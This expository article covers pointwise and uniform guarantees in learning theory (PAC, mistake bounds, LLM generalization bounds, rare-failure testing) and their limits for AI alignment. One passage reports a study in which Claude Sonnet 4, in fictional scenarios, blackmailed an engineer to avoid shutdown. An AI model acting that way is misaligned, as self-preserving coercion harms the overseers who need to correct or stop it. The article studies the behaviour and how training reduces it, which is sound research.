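# Pointwise and Uniform Guarantees in AI Alignment Theory

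## What makes a guarantee pointwise or uniform?

A performance guarantee in learning theory is a theorem that limits how badly a learning procedure can do, given some assumption about the world that produces its data. Many possible worlds nearly always satisfy the assumption. A uniform guarantee is a single bound that holds in all of them. A pointwise guarantee, which learning theorists usually call non-uniform, provides a bound for each world, but the bounds may differ and no single bound covers every world. An eventual guarantee is weaker still, ensuring that the learner behaves well after some finite time without indicating when that time comes.

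These distinctions matter in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their designers intend, because a model can do well on its training loss and then act unsafely in a different setting. This standard example comes from *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute. A theorem is reassuring in such a case only if its bound covers the different setting and is small enough to matter.

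### Learners, hypotheses and losses

A learner is a rule that turns past observations into a prediction. In each round, the learner receives a question, predicts the answer, and then receives the true answer, and a loss function scores the prediction. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the total loss is the number of mistakes. A hypothesis is a rule that gives an answer to every question and might be the true one. The hypothesis class is a set of hypotheses that is assumed to contain the true one, though it may not.

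In the realizable setting, theorists assume that the truth lies in the hypothesis class. In the agnostic setting, they drop this assumption and compare the learner with the best hypothesis in the class. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives the example of an email provider training a spam filter on labels from its users. Users click carelessly, and some mark as spam a newsletter that others want. No filtering rule fits such labels perfectly, so the provider can only hope for a filter nearly as accurate as the best rule in its class. If that rule is bad, a filter that meets the agnostic guarantee can still be bad.

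The agnostic setting also changes the form a bound can take. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) shows this with two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1", and true answers set by fair coin tosses. Any learner will get half the answers wrong on average, but after $T$ tosses, one of the hypotheses will often have done better than that by roughly $\sqrt{T}$ answers through luck alone. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best hypothesis in hindsight, so expected regret must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. A finite bound on total mistakes is therefore something to look for in the realizable setting.

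### The order of the quantifiers

Whether a guarantee is pointwise or uniform depends on the order of "for every" and "there is". If for every door in an office there is a key that opens it, the guarantee is pointwise, because different doors may need different keys. Putting "there is a key" before "for every door" makes the guarantee uniform, meaning that one key opens every door. The pointwise guarantee does not imply the uniform one.

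Lu supplies exact forms for online learning, where the learner answers an endless sequence of questions and finds out after each one whether it was right. The source of the questions goes by the name of Nature. Nature fixes a true hypothesis $h$ before the start and then poses questions $x = x_1, x_2, \dots$ in any order it likes. Write $\mathrm{err}(h,x)$ for the number of mistakes the learner ever makes, and $\ell_t$ for its loss at step $t$. From strongest to weakest, the guarantees are:

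| Guarantee | Form | What the bound may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $\exists m\ \forall h\ \forall x:\ \mathrm{err}(h,x)\le m$ | the class alone |
| Pointwise | $\forall h\ \exists m\ \forall x:\ \mathrm{err}(h,x)\le m$ | the true hypothesis |
| Finite on each sequence (Lu's "consistent") | $\forall h\ \forall x\ \exists m:\ \mathrm{err}(h,x)\le m$ | the true hypothesis and the questions |
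| Convergence in the limit | $\forall h\ \forall x\ \forall \varepsilon>0\ \exists T\ \forall t>T:\ \ell_t\le\varepsilon$ | no bound on the total |

In every row, we choose the learner first, and that one learner must work for every hypothesis in the class. If we could choose it after $h$, there would be nothing to prove, because we could pick a learner that always outputs $h$.

One of Lu's examples illustrates the first three rows. The truth is a hidden whole number $n \ge 0$. Nature asks about positive whole numbers, and the right answer for $x$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $n$ and 0 otherwise.

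No learner has a uniform bound on this class. Nature can start from a range of $2^k$ candidates for $n$, ask about the middle, and declare whatever the learner answers to be wrong. Half the candidates survive, and Nature repeats the trick, for $k$ mistakes in all, with $k$ as large as it likes. (This looks like cheating, since Nature seems to choose $n$ late. But a deterministic learner is predictable, so Nature could have worked out the whole exchange beforehand and fixed the surviving $n$ at the outset.)

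A pointwise bound does exist. Suppose the learner always acts on the smallest value of $n$ that fits the answers so far. This guess never exceeds the true $n$, and each mistake raises it by at least one, so the learner makes at most $n$ mistakes, whatever order the questions come in.

The guarantee depends on both the learner and the class, so a different learner for the same class can have a weaker one. Suppose a learner answers 0 until its first mistake, at some number $x$. Only the $x$ candidates below that number remain, and if the learner then follows the majority of the surviving candidates, it makes at most about $\log_2 x$ further mistakes. That is finite on every sequence. But Nature chooses $x$ and can start with an arbitrarily large one, so this learner has no mistake bound that depends on $n$ alone, even when $n$ is 0.

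Lu takes the pointwise form as the right target for a theory of induction, finding uniform bounds too much to ask and consistency uninformative, because a bound that depends on the questions emerges only after the fact. (Lu also characterizes exactly which classes allow a pointwise bound.)

With right-or-wrong losses, the bottom two rows of the table coincide, because a sequence of 0s and 1s that converges to 0 is 0 from some point on. The rows differ when losses can take intermediate values. For example, a forecaster's error of $1/\log t$ at step $t$ converges to 0 but never reaches it. A rate bound, a formula for how large the error can still be at step $t$, would show how slow the convergence is, but a limit theorem alone does not include one. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) mentions the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking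 at the most similar old ones. It converges to the best achievable accuracy under every distribution of data, but its performance up to any given sample size can be arbitrarily bad.

Swapping quantifiers can make the same class look both learnable and unlearnable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give an example in *Understanding Machine Learning*, the class of all yes/no rules on a countably infinite set of inputs. By the no-free-lunch theorem, for any learner and any number of training examples, there is a world in which the learner probably does badly. Yet a program that memorizes its examples and gives a default answer everywhere else becomes accurate in every world once it has enough of them. Both results hold because the number of examples needed depends on the world, and no single number is enough for every world.

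Pointwise and uniform guarantees for the same problem can differ about as much as possible. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with $Q$-Aggregation* (2026) describes a countable class, under squared error, on which no deterministic learner can get its worst-case excess loss below 1/4 at any sample size. A learner that ignores the data and always predicts 1/2 already achieves 1/4. Yet under each fixed distribution in this problem, a learner's excess loss can fall almost exponentially fast.

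### Counting errors and dating them

A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner ever makes. A deadline is a time, known in advance, after which the promised behaviour holds. A mistake bound does not imply a deadline, even in very simple classes.

Let hypothesis $k$ output 0 at every step before step $k$ and 1 from then on, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ The learner predicts 0 until it sees a 1, and predicts 1 from then on. It makes at most one mistake whatever $k$ is, so the mistake bound is uniform. But the time of the mistake has no uniform bound, because the mistake comes at step $k$ and $k$ can be arbitrarily large.

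A cleverer learner would not help. For any proposed deadline $T$, the learner must predict step $T+1$ after seeing $T$ zeros. If it predicts 0, it errs under the hypothesis that switches at $T+1$; if it predicts 1, it errs under the one that switches at $T+2$. So although the errors eventually end under each hypothesis, no single deadline works for all of them.

For the class of all sequences that contain finitely many 1s, even the number of mistakes has only a pointwise bound. A learner that always predicts 0 makes as many mistakes as the true sequence has 1s, which is a finite number for each sequence but has no common limit across the class. No other learner has a uniform bound either, because for any n, the class contains a sequence that contradicts the learner's first n predictions and is 0 from then on.

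The examples also differ in whether the learner can tell when its errors have ended. In the switching class it can, because once it sees the first 1 it knows the rest of the sequence. If the class also includes the sequence that is 0 forever, this is no longer guaranteed, because a learner that has seen a million zeros cannot tell whether the sequence is constant or will switch later.

| Class | Common limit on the count | Common deadline | Sign that the errors are over |
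|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at step $k$, with $k \le 100$ | yes, 1 | yes, step 100 | yes |
| Switch at step $k$, any $k$ | yes, 1 | no | yes, the first 1 |
| The same, plus the all-0 sequence | yes, 1 | no | no |
| Finitely many 1s | no | no | no |

Wu and Santhanam (2020), in *Prediction with eventual almost sure guarantees*, give formal versions of these properties for worlds that produce data at random. The version with a deadline requires a single step $n$ such that, in every world of the class, the probability of any error after step $n$ is at most some small $\eta$. The eventual version requires only that the number of errors be finite with probability one. An intermediate version also requires a stopping rule, which is a test on the data that eventually signals that the errors are over and has a probability below $\eta$ of doing so too soon. They prove that, when the learner sees its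 mistakes, the eventual version holds exactly when, for every $\eta$, the class is the union of an increasing sequence of smaller classes that each have a deadline. For the switching class, those could be $k \le 100$, $k \le 1000$ and so on, but nobody can say in advance which of them contain the true world.

Sometimes the learner never finds out that it was wrong. The information theorist Thomas Cover asked whether the unknown bias of a coin is a rational number. He found a procedure that, with probability one, gives only finitely many wrong verdicts, for every rational bias and for all irrational ones outside a set of measure zero. Leshem (2026), in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, calls this eventual correctness, meaning that the verdict may change at first but must eventually settle. Because rational and irrational numbers lie arbitrarily close together, no finite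 number of tosses can separate them for certain, so the current verdict may still be wrong. Such a guarantee may still have some value, but no one can use it to determine when to start relying on the answer.

Even when a class contains only two rules, it can be impossible to predict when a learner will make a mistake. If the two rules agree on every input except one, a learner that starts with the wrong rule makes a single mistake, when it is first asked about that input. That could be the first question or the billionth. Knowing which rule is true doesn't help predict the timing, which depends entirely on the questions.

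### What else a guarantee can range over

So far "uniform" has meant uniform over hypotheses. A bound can also be uniform over any other quantity in the theorem, and a bound that is uniform over one quantity may not be uniform over another.

Inputs are the most obvious case. A classifier with an average error of 1% may be wrong on every input of some rare type, as long as that type makes up less than 1% of the data. A low average error does not protect against someone who searches for that type. AISI lists both an adversary's worst-case prompt and a shift in the input distribution among the ways a well-trained model can come to act unsafely.

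A guarantee can also be pointwise or uniform over distributions. Devale and colleagues describe four notions of learnability that "differ only in the order of the quantifiers". Each bounds the learner's excess error after $n$ examples by $C \cdot R(cn)$, where $R$ is a fixed rate and $C$ and $c$ are constants that scale it. In the uniform case, the constants depend on neither how the labels arise nor the distribution of the unlabelled inputs. In the other three cases, they may depend on only the labels, only the inputs, or both. A bound that depends only on the inputs suits the email provider well, because its archive of messages exists before anyone decides whether to filter for spam or for phishing. But such a bound is neither stronger nor weaker than one that depends only on the labels.

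A guarantee whose bound can depend on more may still be harder to meet. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) points to classes in which every labelling rule has an error bound that shrinks to zero over all input distributions at once, but no single rate $R$ works for the whole class, even with constants that depend on the distribution. The guarantee with distribution-dependent constants is harder to meet here because it requires all labelling rules to share a rate, while the other lets each rule have its own. So the ladder from uniform down to eventual ranks guarantees reliably only when they require the same kind of rate.

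Training runs are easier to overlook. Most theorems about random data hold "with probability at least $1-\delta$", where the probability is over the draw of the training set. Such a theorem covers most of the runs that could have happened, but a developer has only one run and wants to know about that one. Sterkenburg notes that a guarantee made before sampling, that training error will probably be close to true error, does not by itself entail that a particular trained classifier with low training error probably has low true error. Reaching that conclusion takes a further step of reasoning, which statisticians have supplied in more than one way.

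### Three questions to put to a theorem

Much of this comes down to asking what the bound depends on, whether anyone can know that quantity, and which loss it limits.

You can usually tell whether a guarantee is pointwise or uniform from the order of the quantifiers in its statement or from the arguments of a function such as $m(h)$. The bound may depend on the size of the class, the position of the truth in some ordering, the data distribution, or the order in which questions arrive.

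Guarantees also differ in when the user can calculate their bounds. Some bounds are available before any data arrive. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David stress that uniform guarantees tell the user how many examples to collect, while pointwise ones do not, because there the number depends on which hypothesis is best. Sterkenburg calls the resulting error bounds oracle bounds because they contain a term whose size only an oracle could supply. Some pointwise methods also come with a second bound, which the user can calculate after training from the training error and the hypothesis that the learner picked. With an eventual guarantee, there may be no bound to calculate at any stage. The user can still test the finished predictor on fresh examples, but the evidence of its accuracy then comes from the test rather than the theorem.

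A theorem can bound the wrong loss very tightly. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, compare two common guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards over repeated episodes. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound limits the number of episodes in which the agent falls short of the best policy by more than a chosen $\varepsilon$. An agent can meet this bound and still fall short by $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode. A regret bound limits the sum of the shortfalls, which does not distinguish a few severe failures from many small ones. In their example of drug treatment, rare severe complications and frequent mild side effects can add up to the same total. Because regret bounds grow with the number of episodes, an algorithm with optimal regret could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

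## What does PAC learning guarantee, and when does the bound depend on the target?

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, is the standard example of a uniform guarantee. A learner receives $m$ labelled examples, drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and outputs a classifier. The classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution. The user chooses in advance the error $\varepsilon$ that she will tolerate and the probability $\delta$ with which she will accept a worse result. "Approximately" refers to $\varepsilon$ and "probably" to $\delta$. A class of hypotheses is PAC learnable if there is a learner and a function $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ such that, for every distribution and every true hypothesis in the class, $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ examples are enough for the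 learner to achieve error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the agnostic version, the error only has to be within $\varepsilon$ of the error of the best hypothesis in the class.

### Counting hypotheses

For a finite class in the realizable setting, the proof takes only a few lines. Let the learner output any hypothesis that fits all $m$ examples, and call a hypothesis bad if its error is above $\varepsilon$. A bad hypothesis labels a random example correctly with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits all $m$ of them with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the data is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ gives

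$$m \ \ge\ \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a class of $2^{1000}$ hypotheses, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, $\ln|H|$ is about 693 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 7. About 70,000 examples are therefore enough, even though the class has about $10^{301}$ members. Increasing the confidence by cutting $\delta$ to one in a billion adds only about 1,400 examples, but increasing the accuracy by cutting $\varepsilon$ to one in a million raises the total to about 700 million.

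The user knows every quantity on the right-hand side before she collects any data, but she may not know whether the target is in the hypothesis class. If she drops that assumption, the standard bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$, because the learner must estimate how often each hypothesis errs and can no longer discard a hypothesis after one error. The sample size in the same example then rises to about 14 million.

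### Classes that are too rich

For an infinite class $\ln|H|$ is useless, and the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, takes its place. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules on a line, which answer 1 from some point onwards, have VC dimension 1: they can give a single input either label, but they can't label the left one of two inputs 1 and the right one 0. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. In the realizable setting the best worst-case error after $n$ examples is then roughly the VC dimension divided by $n$. (A uniform mistake bound implies PAC learnability, but the converse fails, and thresholds on a line are a counterexample.)

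If the VC dimension is infinite, the no-free-lunch argument rules out any uniform bound. For any sample size $m$, there are $2m$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose these inputs are equally likely and are labelled by fair coin tosses. After $m$ examples, the learner has seen at most half of them and can do no better than guess on the rest. Its expected error, averaged over the labellings, is therefore at least 1/4, so some hypothesis in the class gives a labelling for which the learner's expected error is at least 1/4. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the same argument applies to a larger set of inputs.

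It can be impossible to determine whether a class is learnable. In *Undecidability of Learnability*, Caro (2021) builds a class from any formal system for proving theorems. Its hypotheses are 0–1 sequences with finitely many 1s, where position $n$ may hold a 1 only if the $n$-th pair of theorems contradict each other. If the system is consistent, the class contains only the all-0 sequence and is trivially learnable. If it is inconsistent, infinitely many pairs contradict each other and the VC dimension is infinite. So the class is learnable exactly when the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A second construction ties learnability to whether a given computer program halts, so no algorithm can decide learnability for every class. Earlier work by others on a problem called "estimating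 the maximum" had shown that one form of learnability is independent of the standard axioms of set theory.

These classes are contrived, and mathematicians know the VC dimension of many useful classes. Caro's theorem limits a checker that would take any proposed class and report whether a uniform bound exists. Mathematicians can still prove bounds for particular classes.

### Letting the bound depend on the target

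In 1988 Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai relaxed the PAC definition by letting the number of examples depend on the true hypothesis, though still not on the distribution of inputs. They called this nonuniform learnability. It is a pointwise guarantee, and it covers many classes of infinite VC dimension, including the set of all computer programs that give yes/no answers. (Fitting such programs to data may be beyond any computer, but the definition counts only examples.)

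The method behind it, structural risk minimization, spends the failure probability $\delta$ unevenly. Write each hypothesis $h$ in a binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and let $L(h)$ be its length in bits. The numbers $2^{-L(h)}$ then add up to at most 1. In the finite case every hypothesis got an equal share of $\delta$; now give $h$ the share $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$. The earlier argument goes through unchanged, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis that fits all $m$ examples has an error of at most

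$$\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

Suppose the learner outputs the shortest hypothesis that fits the data. This can't be longer than the true hypothesis, $h^*$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most $\varepsilon$ once $m$ reaches $(L(h^*)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, a 100-bit $h^*$ needs about 7,600 examples, a 1,000-bit one needs 70,000, and a 10,000-bit one needs nearly 700,000. The user doesn't know the length of $h^*$ in advance, so she doesn't know how many examples she needs.

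After training, the user can calculate a bound without knowing the target, because she can measure the length of the hypothesis the learner produced. If 70,000 examples yield a 200-bit hypothesis, its error is at most about 0.2%. A 5,000-bit hypothesis would have a bound of about 5%. Above roughly 101,000 bits, the bound exceeds 100% and is vacuous, meaning it would hold whatever the learner did.

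The user can keep collecting data until the calculated bound drops below $\varepsilon$, provided she splits $\delta$ among her checks, say $\delta/(k(k+1))$ for the $k$-th. If she doubles the sample each time and the target has a finite description, she is sure to stop eventually. Wu and Santhanam's intermediate guarantee requires this kind of stopping rule.

With noisy labels, there may be no hypothesis that fits all the training data. Structural risk minimization then picks the hypothesis with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty, $\sqrt{(L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta))/2m}$. Whether or not the labels are noisy, the user must fix the code before she sees the data. Otherwise she could assign a one-bit codeword to whatever rule training produces and claim a low error bound that the theorem does not justify.

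### What the best bounds for language models cover

Most of the useful bounds for language models also use description length. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) classes bounds based on VC dimension as intractable or vacuous for deep networks. A model with billions of parameters could in principle memorize an enormous amount. But if someone can compress the trained model without hurting its performance much, the complexity penalty in a description-length bound depends only on the size of the compressed version.

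Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, applied this to the Pythia models, whose training data are public. The first bounds of this kind treated whole documents as the examples. Models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so these bounds required compressing the model so much that it performed badly. Finzi and colleagues instead count tokens, the word fragments that a model predicts one at a time, and store each parameter in 4 bits. In a typical case they work through, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the bound adds about 1.8, which guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens on the training text, about 45 under the bound, and all 50,000 when guessing.

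This bound limits the average loss when each next token is drawn afresh after a context from the training data. Finzi and colleagues point out that it does not limit the quality of text the model writes itself. The model's behavior as an agent is even further outside the bound's scope.

A non-vacuous bound can also be only slightly better than guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of interpretable features a model uses. For GPT-2 Small, its bound is 14.84 bits per token, while guessing gives a loss of 15.62 and the measured loss is 7.37. With a smaller calibration set, the bound rises to 20.11, which is worse than guessing. Bazinet and colleagues get tighter bounds on a narrower task, classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, without altering the GPT-2 model they study. They train a simpler surrogate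 that has a good bound of its own, then add to that bound how often the surrogate and the original disagree on fresh unlabelled inputs.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) give the strongest result for a current training method. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database query problems with answers that a program can check. The penalty in their bound depends only on the change that fine-tuning makes to the model, not on how the learner found that change. So they first trained a large, unconstrained update, then trained a tiny one to imitate it and rounded the tiny update's parameters to five possible values. The small version kept 84–97% of the large one's accuracy. In all four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage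 points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the accuracy on the training problems.

These are lower bounds on mean accuracy over new problems from the training distribution. Zhu and colleagues state that the bounds fail if the problems in deployment come from a different distribution, and that nobody has shown that the necessary compression is possible for much larger models. The theorem also assumes that the base model was fixed before the training problems were drawn, which is hard to verify when the problems come from public collections.

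If a developer tests a finished model on 10,000 fresh problems, a standard inequality implies with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is no more than about 1.2 percentage points below its score. This guarantee is tighter than the generalization bounds above and far simpler, and it requires no compression. Generalization bounds currently add little to a good test as evidence about one finished system. They are mainly of interest because they help explain why training data alone can produce a model that works on new data.

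### Rates for one distribution at a time

Benedek and Itai's bound depends on the target but must still hold for every input distribution. *A Theory of Universal Learning* lets the bound depend on both the target and the distribution. The argument is that a developer usually draws more and more data from one source, whereas the worst-case distribution in PAC learning can be different at every sample size.

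The main theorem is that in the realizable setting, apart from trivial cases, the best achievable expected error after $n$ examples follows one of only three patterns: it falls exponentially, falls like $1/n$, or can fall arbitrarily slowly. The error falls exponentially for finite classes and for the hidden-whole-number class of the previous section, and like $1/n$ for thresholds on the real line. Learning can be arbitrarily slow for the class of all (measurable) rules, because for any learner and any rate, there is a distribution under which the learner's error exceeds that rate infinitely often.

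In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) extended this to the agnostic setting and found four rates. In both settings, the rate depends on whether certain infinite trees exist. A Littlestone tree is a branching series of questions in which every run of answers fits some hypothesis in the class. A VCL tree is similar, but its questions come in batches that grow from level to level.

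| Class | Realizable rate | Agnostic rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-n}$ |
| Infinite, with no infinite Littlestone tree | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-o(n)}$, just short of exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, but no infinite VCL tree | $1/n$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ |
| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

The entry $o(n^{-1/2})$ means that the excess error eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n^{-1/2}$. No specific faster rate holds for all distributions, so there is no general bound on the sample size needed for a given improvement over the uniform rate. *Marginal-Nonuniform PAC Learnability* covers the case where the bound may depend on the distribution of inputs but not on the target, and again finds three possible rates.

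An exponential rate can still be slow if its constants are bad. For a finite class, the learner's probability of choosing a wrong rule is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon_0)^n$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest non-zero error of any hypothesis under the actual distribution. If some wrong rule differs from the truth on one input in a billion, $\varepsilon_0$ is at most $10^{-9}$, and the bound takes at least a billion examples to fall much. Until then, the learner may well be using the wrong rule. Its average error is tiny, but the error could still be serious if that one input in a billion is important.

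### Rare failures and clean test records

PAC learning has the same weakness because it bounds an average over inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a system that causes a disaster once in a million requests can meet the bound, which allows errors 10,000 times as often. Giving disasters a larger weight in the loss doesn't solve the problem, because the usual bounds for noisy data scale with the largest possible loss. Counting a disaster as a million ordinary errors therefore makes the bound a million times looser.

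Testing a finished system is the easiest case, because there is only one hypothesis and the term $\ln|H|$ vanishes. If the system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ equal to one in a million, this falls to 5% at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})} \approx 3{,}000{,}000.$$

A developer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million needs about three million tests without a failure. If she wants to allow for one failure, she needs about 4.7 million. If she changes the system in response to what she finds, she has a new system and, strictly speaking, has to start counting again.

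Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem long ago. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* says that many requirements for such software are near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. To demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the same formula requires about 340,000 years of operation without failure.

AI safety benchmarks are much smaller. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the formula puts its rate of harmful answers below about 0.6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that for someone undecided between a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000, this result should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 43%. A test with no harmful answers is much better evidence about common harms, since 299 prompts are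 enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence.

Kaur also shows how to get more evidence from each test. Suppose an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the attack fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean responses on a passive benchmark where an unsafe model causes harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe one on 1 in 2,000. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence. Kaur's figures are only illustrative, and a tester would have to establish both success rates for a real attack.

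Another approach is to extrapolate from a smaller evaluation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to elicit a harmful output, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk over many more queries. The experiments covered deployments up to a thousand times the size of the evaluation. This requires much less testing, but the forecast depends on the extreme cases continuing to follow the fitted curve, which no theorem guarantees.

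Developers also worry about kinds of failure they have never seen. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the probability that the next session will show a new kind. If the set of possible outputs is countable, this probability shrinks to zero as testing goes on, but no schedule fixed in advance can be right for every system, because some systems' failures may be spread over very many rare kinds. Their method therefore recalculates the bound after each session, and the developer can check it as often as she likes and stop when it is low enough. Testing eventually stops with probability one, and the chance that it stops too early is at most a level she chooses. This is again a pointwise guarantee with a stopping rule. But the bound leaves out failures of kinds already seen, and it gives every new kind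 the same weight, even a new way of deleting a customer's database.

### When deployment differs from testing

All these calculations assume that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. If deployment makes no input more than $k$ times as likely as testing did, the failure rate can be at most $k$ times as high. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the developer knows how the two distributions differ. Without such knowledge, a clean test record can be very weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a system fails only on one type of input, which has a one in ten million chance of coming up in each test. The system has about a 74% chance of passing three million tests. If users then discover that type of input and it grows to 1% of requests, the system will fail on that 1%. If deployment includes inputs that could never have come up in testing, no finite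 $k$ exists.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, shows how much this can matter for alignment. It used fictional scenarios in which a model could further its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced this only to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the example responses also included reasoning about ethics, and to about 1% with more data of this kind. However, training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits.

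A PAC bound could at best have covered the improvement on new scenarios from the same source. The bound would have been true, but it would not have applied to misbehaviour in general. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because a low score on the scenarios then no longer indicates much about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

They also found training that did carry over. In the test scenarios, the model itself faces a temptation and can act on it. Training on 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the misbehaviour rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had. The resulting model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. PAC theory predicts neither this success nor the earlier failure, because in both cases the test inputs came from a different distribution than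 the training data.

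## What does a bound on the number of mistakes leave open?

A PAC bound no longer applies once deployment inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. A mistake bound still applies, because it holds for every sequence of inputs, including one an adversary picks. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) set out the standard model, a form of online learning with no separate training phase. The learner's score is the largest number of mistakes that any sequence of inputs could cause. The model does assume that the true rule lies in the hypothesis class and that the learner gets correct feedback after every prediction.

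### Halving the class

Suppose the class contains $2^{20}$ hypotheses, about a million. The halving algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that agree with every answer so far and predicts by majority vote. When the vote is wrong, at least half the hypotheses on the list are wrong, and the learner deletes them. Twenty mistakes would cut the list to one hypothesis, the true one, so the learner never makes a twenty-first, even over a billion questions. For any finite class $H$, the learner makes at most $\log_2|H|$ mistakes.

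The true limit can be much lower than the bound. Littlestone's example is the class of rules that answer 1 on exactly one input. There are $2^{20}$ such rules on strings of 20 bits, but the majority votes 0 almost every time, and the first mistake reveals the rule. The halving algorithm therefore makes at most one mistake.

Evaluating every hypothesis is impractical for large classes. Littlestone's main contribution was a fast algorithm, now known as Winnow, for classes such as "answer 1 if at least one of these few attributes is present". The number of mistakes it makes grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes.

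Halving also fails if a single label is wrong, because the learner then permanently deletes the true hypothesis. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) fixes this by giving a hypothesis less weight after an error instead of deleting it. If the best hypothesis disagrees with $m$ of the labels, the learner makes at most a constant times $(\log|H| + m)$ mistakes.

### The best uniform bound

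The Littlestone trees of the previous section, in which every run of answers fits some hypothesis, also give the best possible mistake bound. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth $d$ of its deepest complete tree. For the hidden-number class with $n$ between 0 and 7, the dimension is 3, because Nature can ask about 4, then 2 or 6, then an odd number, and each of the eight possible runs of answers fits exactly one $n$.

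No learner can guarantee fewer than $d$ mistakes. Nature asks the question at the root of the tree, declares the learner's prediction wrong, and follows the branch for the correct answer to the next question. Nature can repeat this until the learner has made $d$ mistakes, and some hypothesis will still fit all the answers.

The standard optimal algorithm achieves exactly $d$. For each possible answer, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the set of hypotheses that would remain, and predicts the answer with the larger dimension. If the current dimension is $d$, the two sets can't both have dimension $d$, because joining their trees under the current question would give a tree of depth $d+1$. So each wrong prediction lowers the dimension by at least one. At dimension 0 only one hypothesis is left, so the algorithm makes no more mistakes.

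An infinite class can have a finite dimension. For example, the class of rules that answer 1 on exactly one real number is uncountable but has dimension 1. The class of thresholds on the real line has infinite dimension, so it has no uniform bound on the number of mistakes.

### A separate bound for each hypothesis

Lu proved that a class allows a finite mistake bound for each hypothesis exactly when it is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension. If a learner has such bounds, it makes at most $n$ mistakes on the group of hypotheses with bound $n$, so each group has finite dimension and the class is a countable union of such groups. The theorem also holds when the questions are drawn at random from an unknown distribution, so random questions do not make any more classes learnable in this sense.

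For the other direction, Lu numbers the classes 1, 2, 3, ... and runs a copy of the standard optimal algorithm, called an "expert", for each one. At every step the learner follows the expert whose index plus number of past mistakes is smallest. Without the index, the learner could go on trying new experts forever and make a mistake with each.

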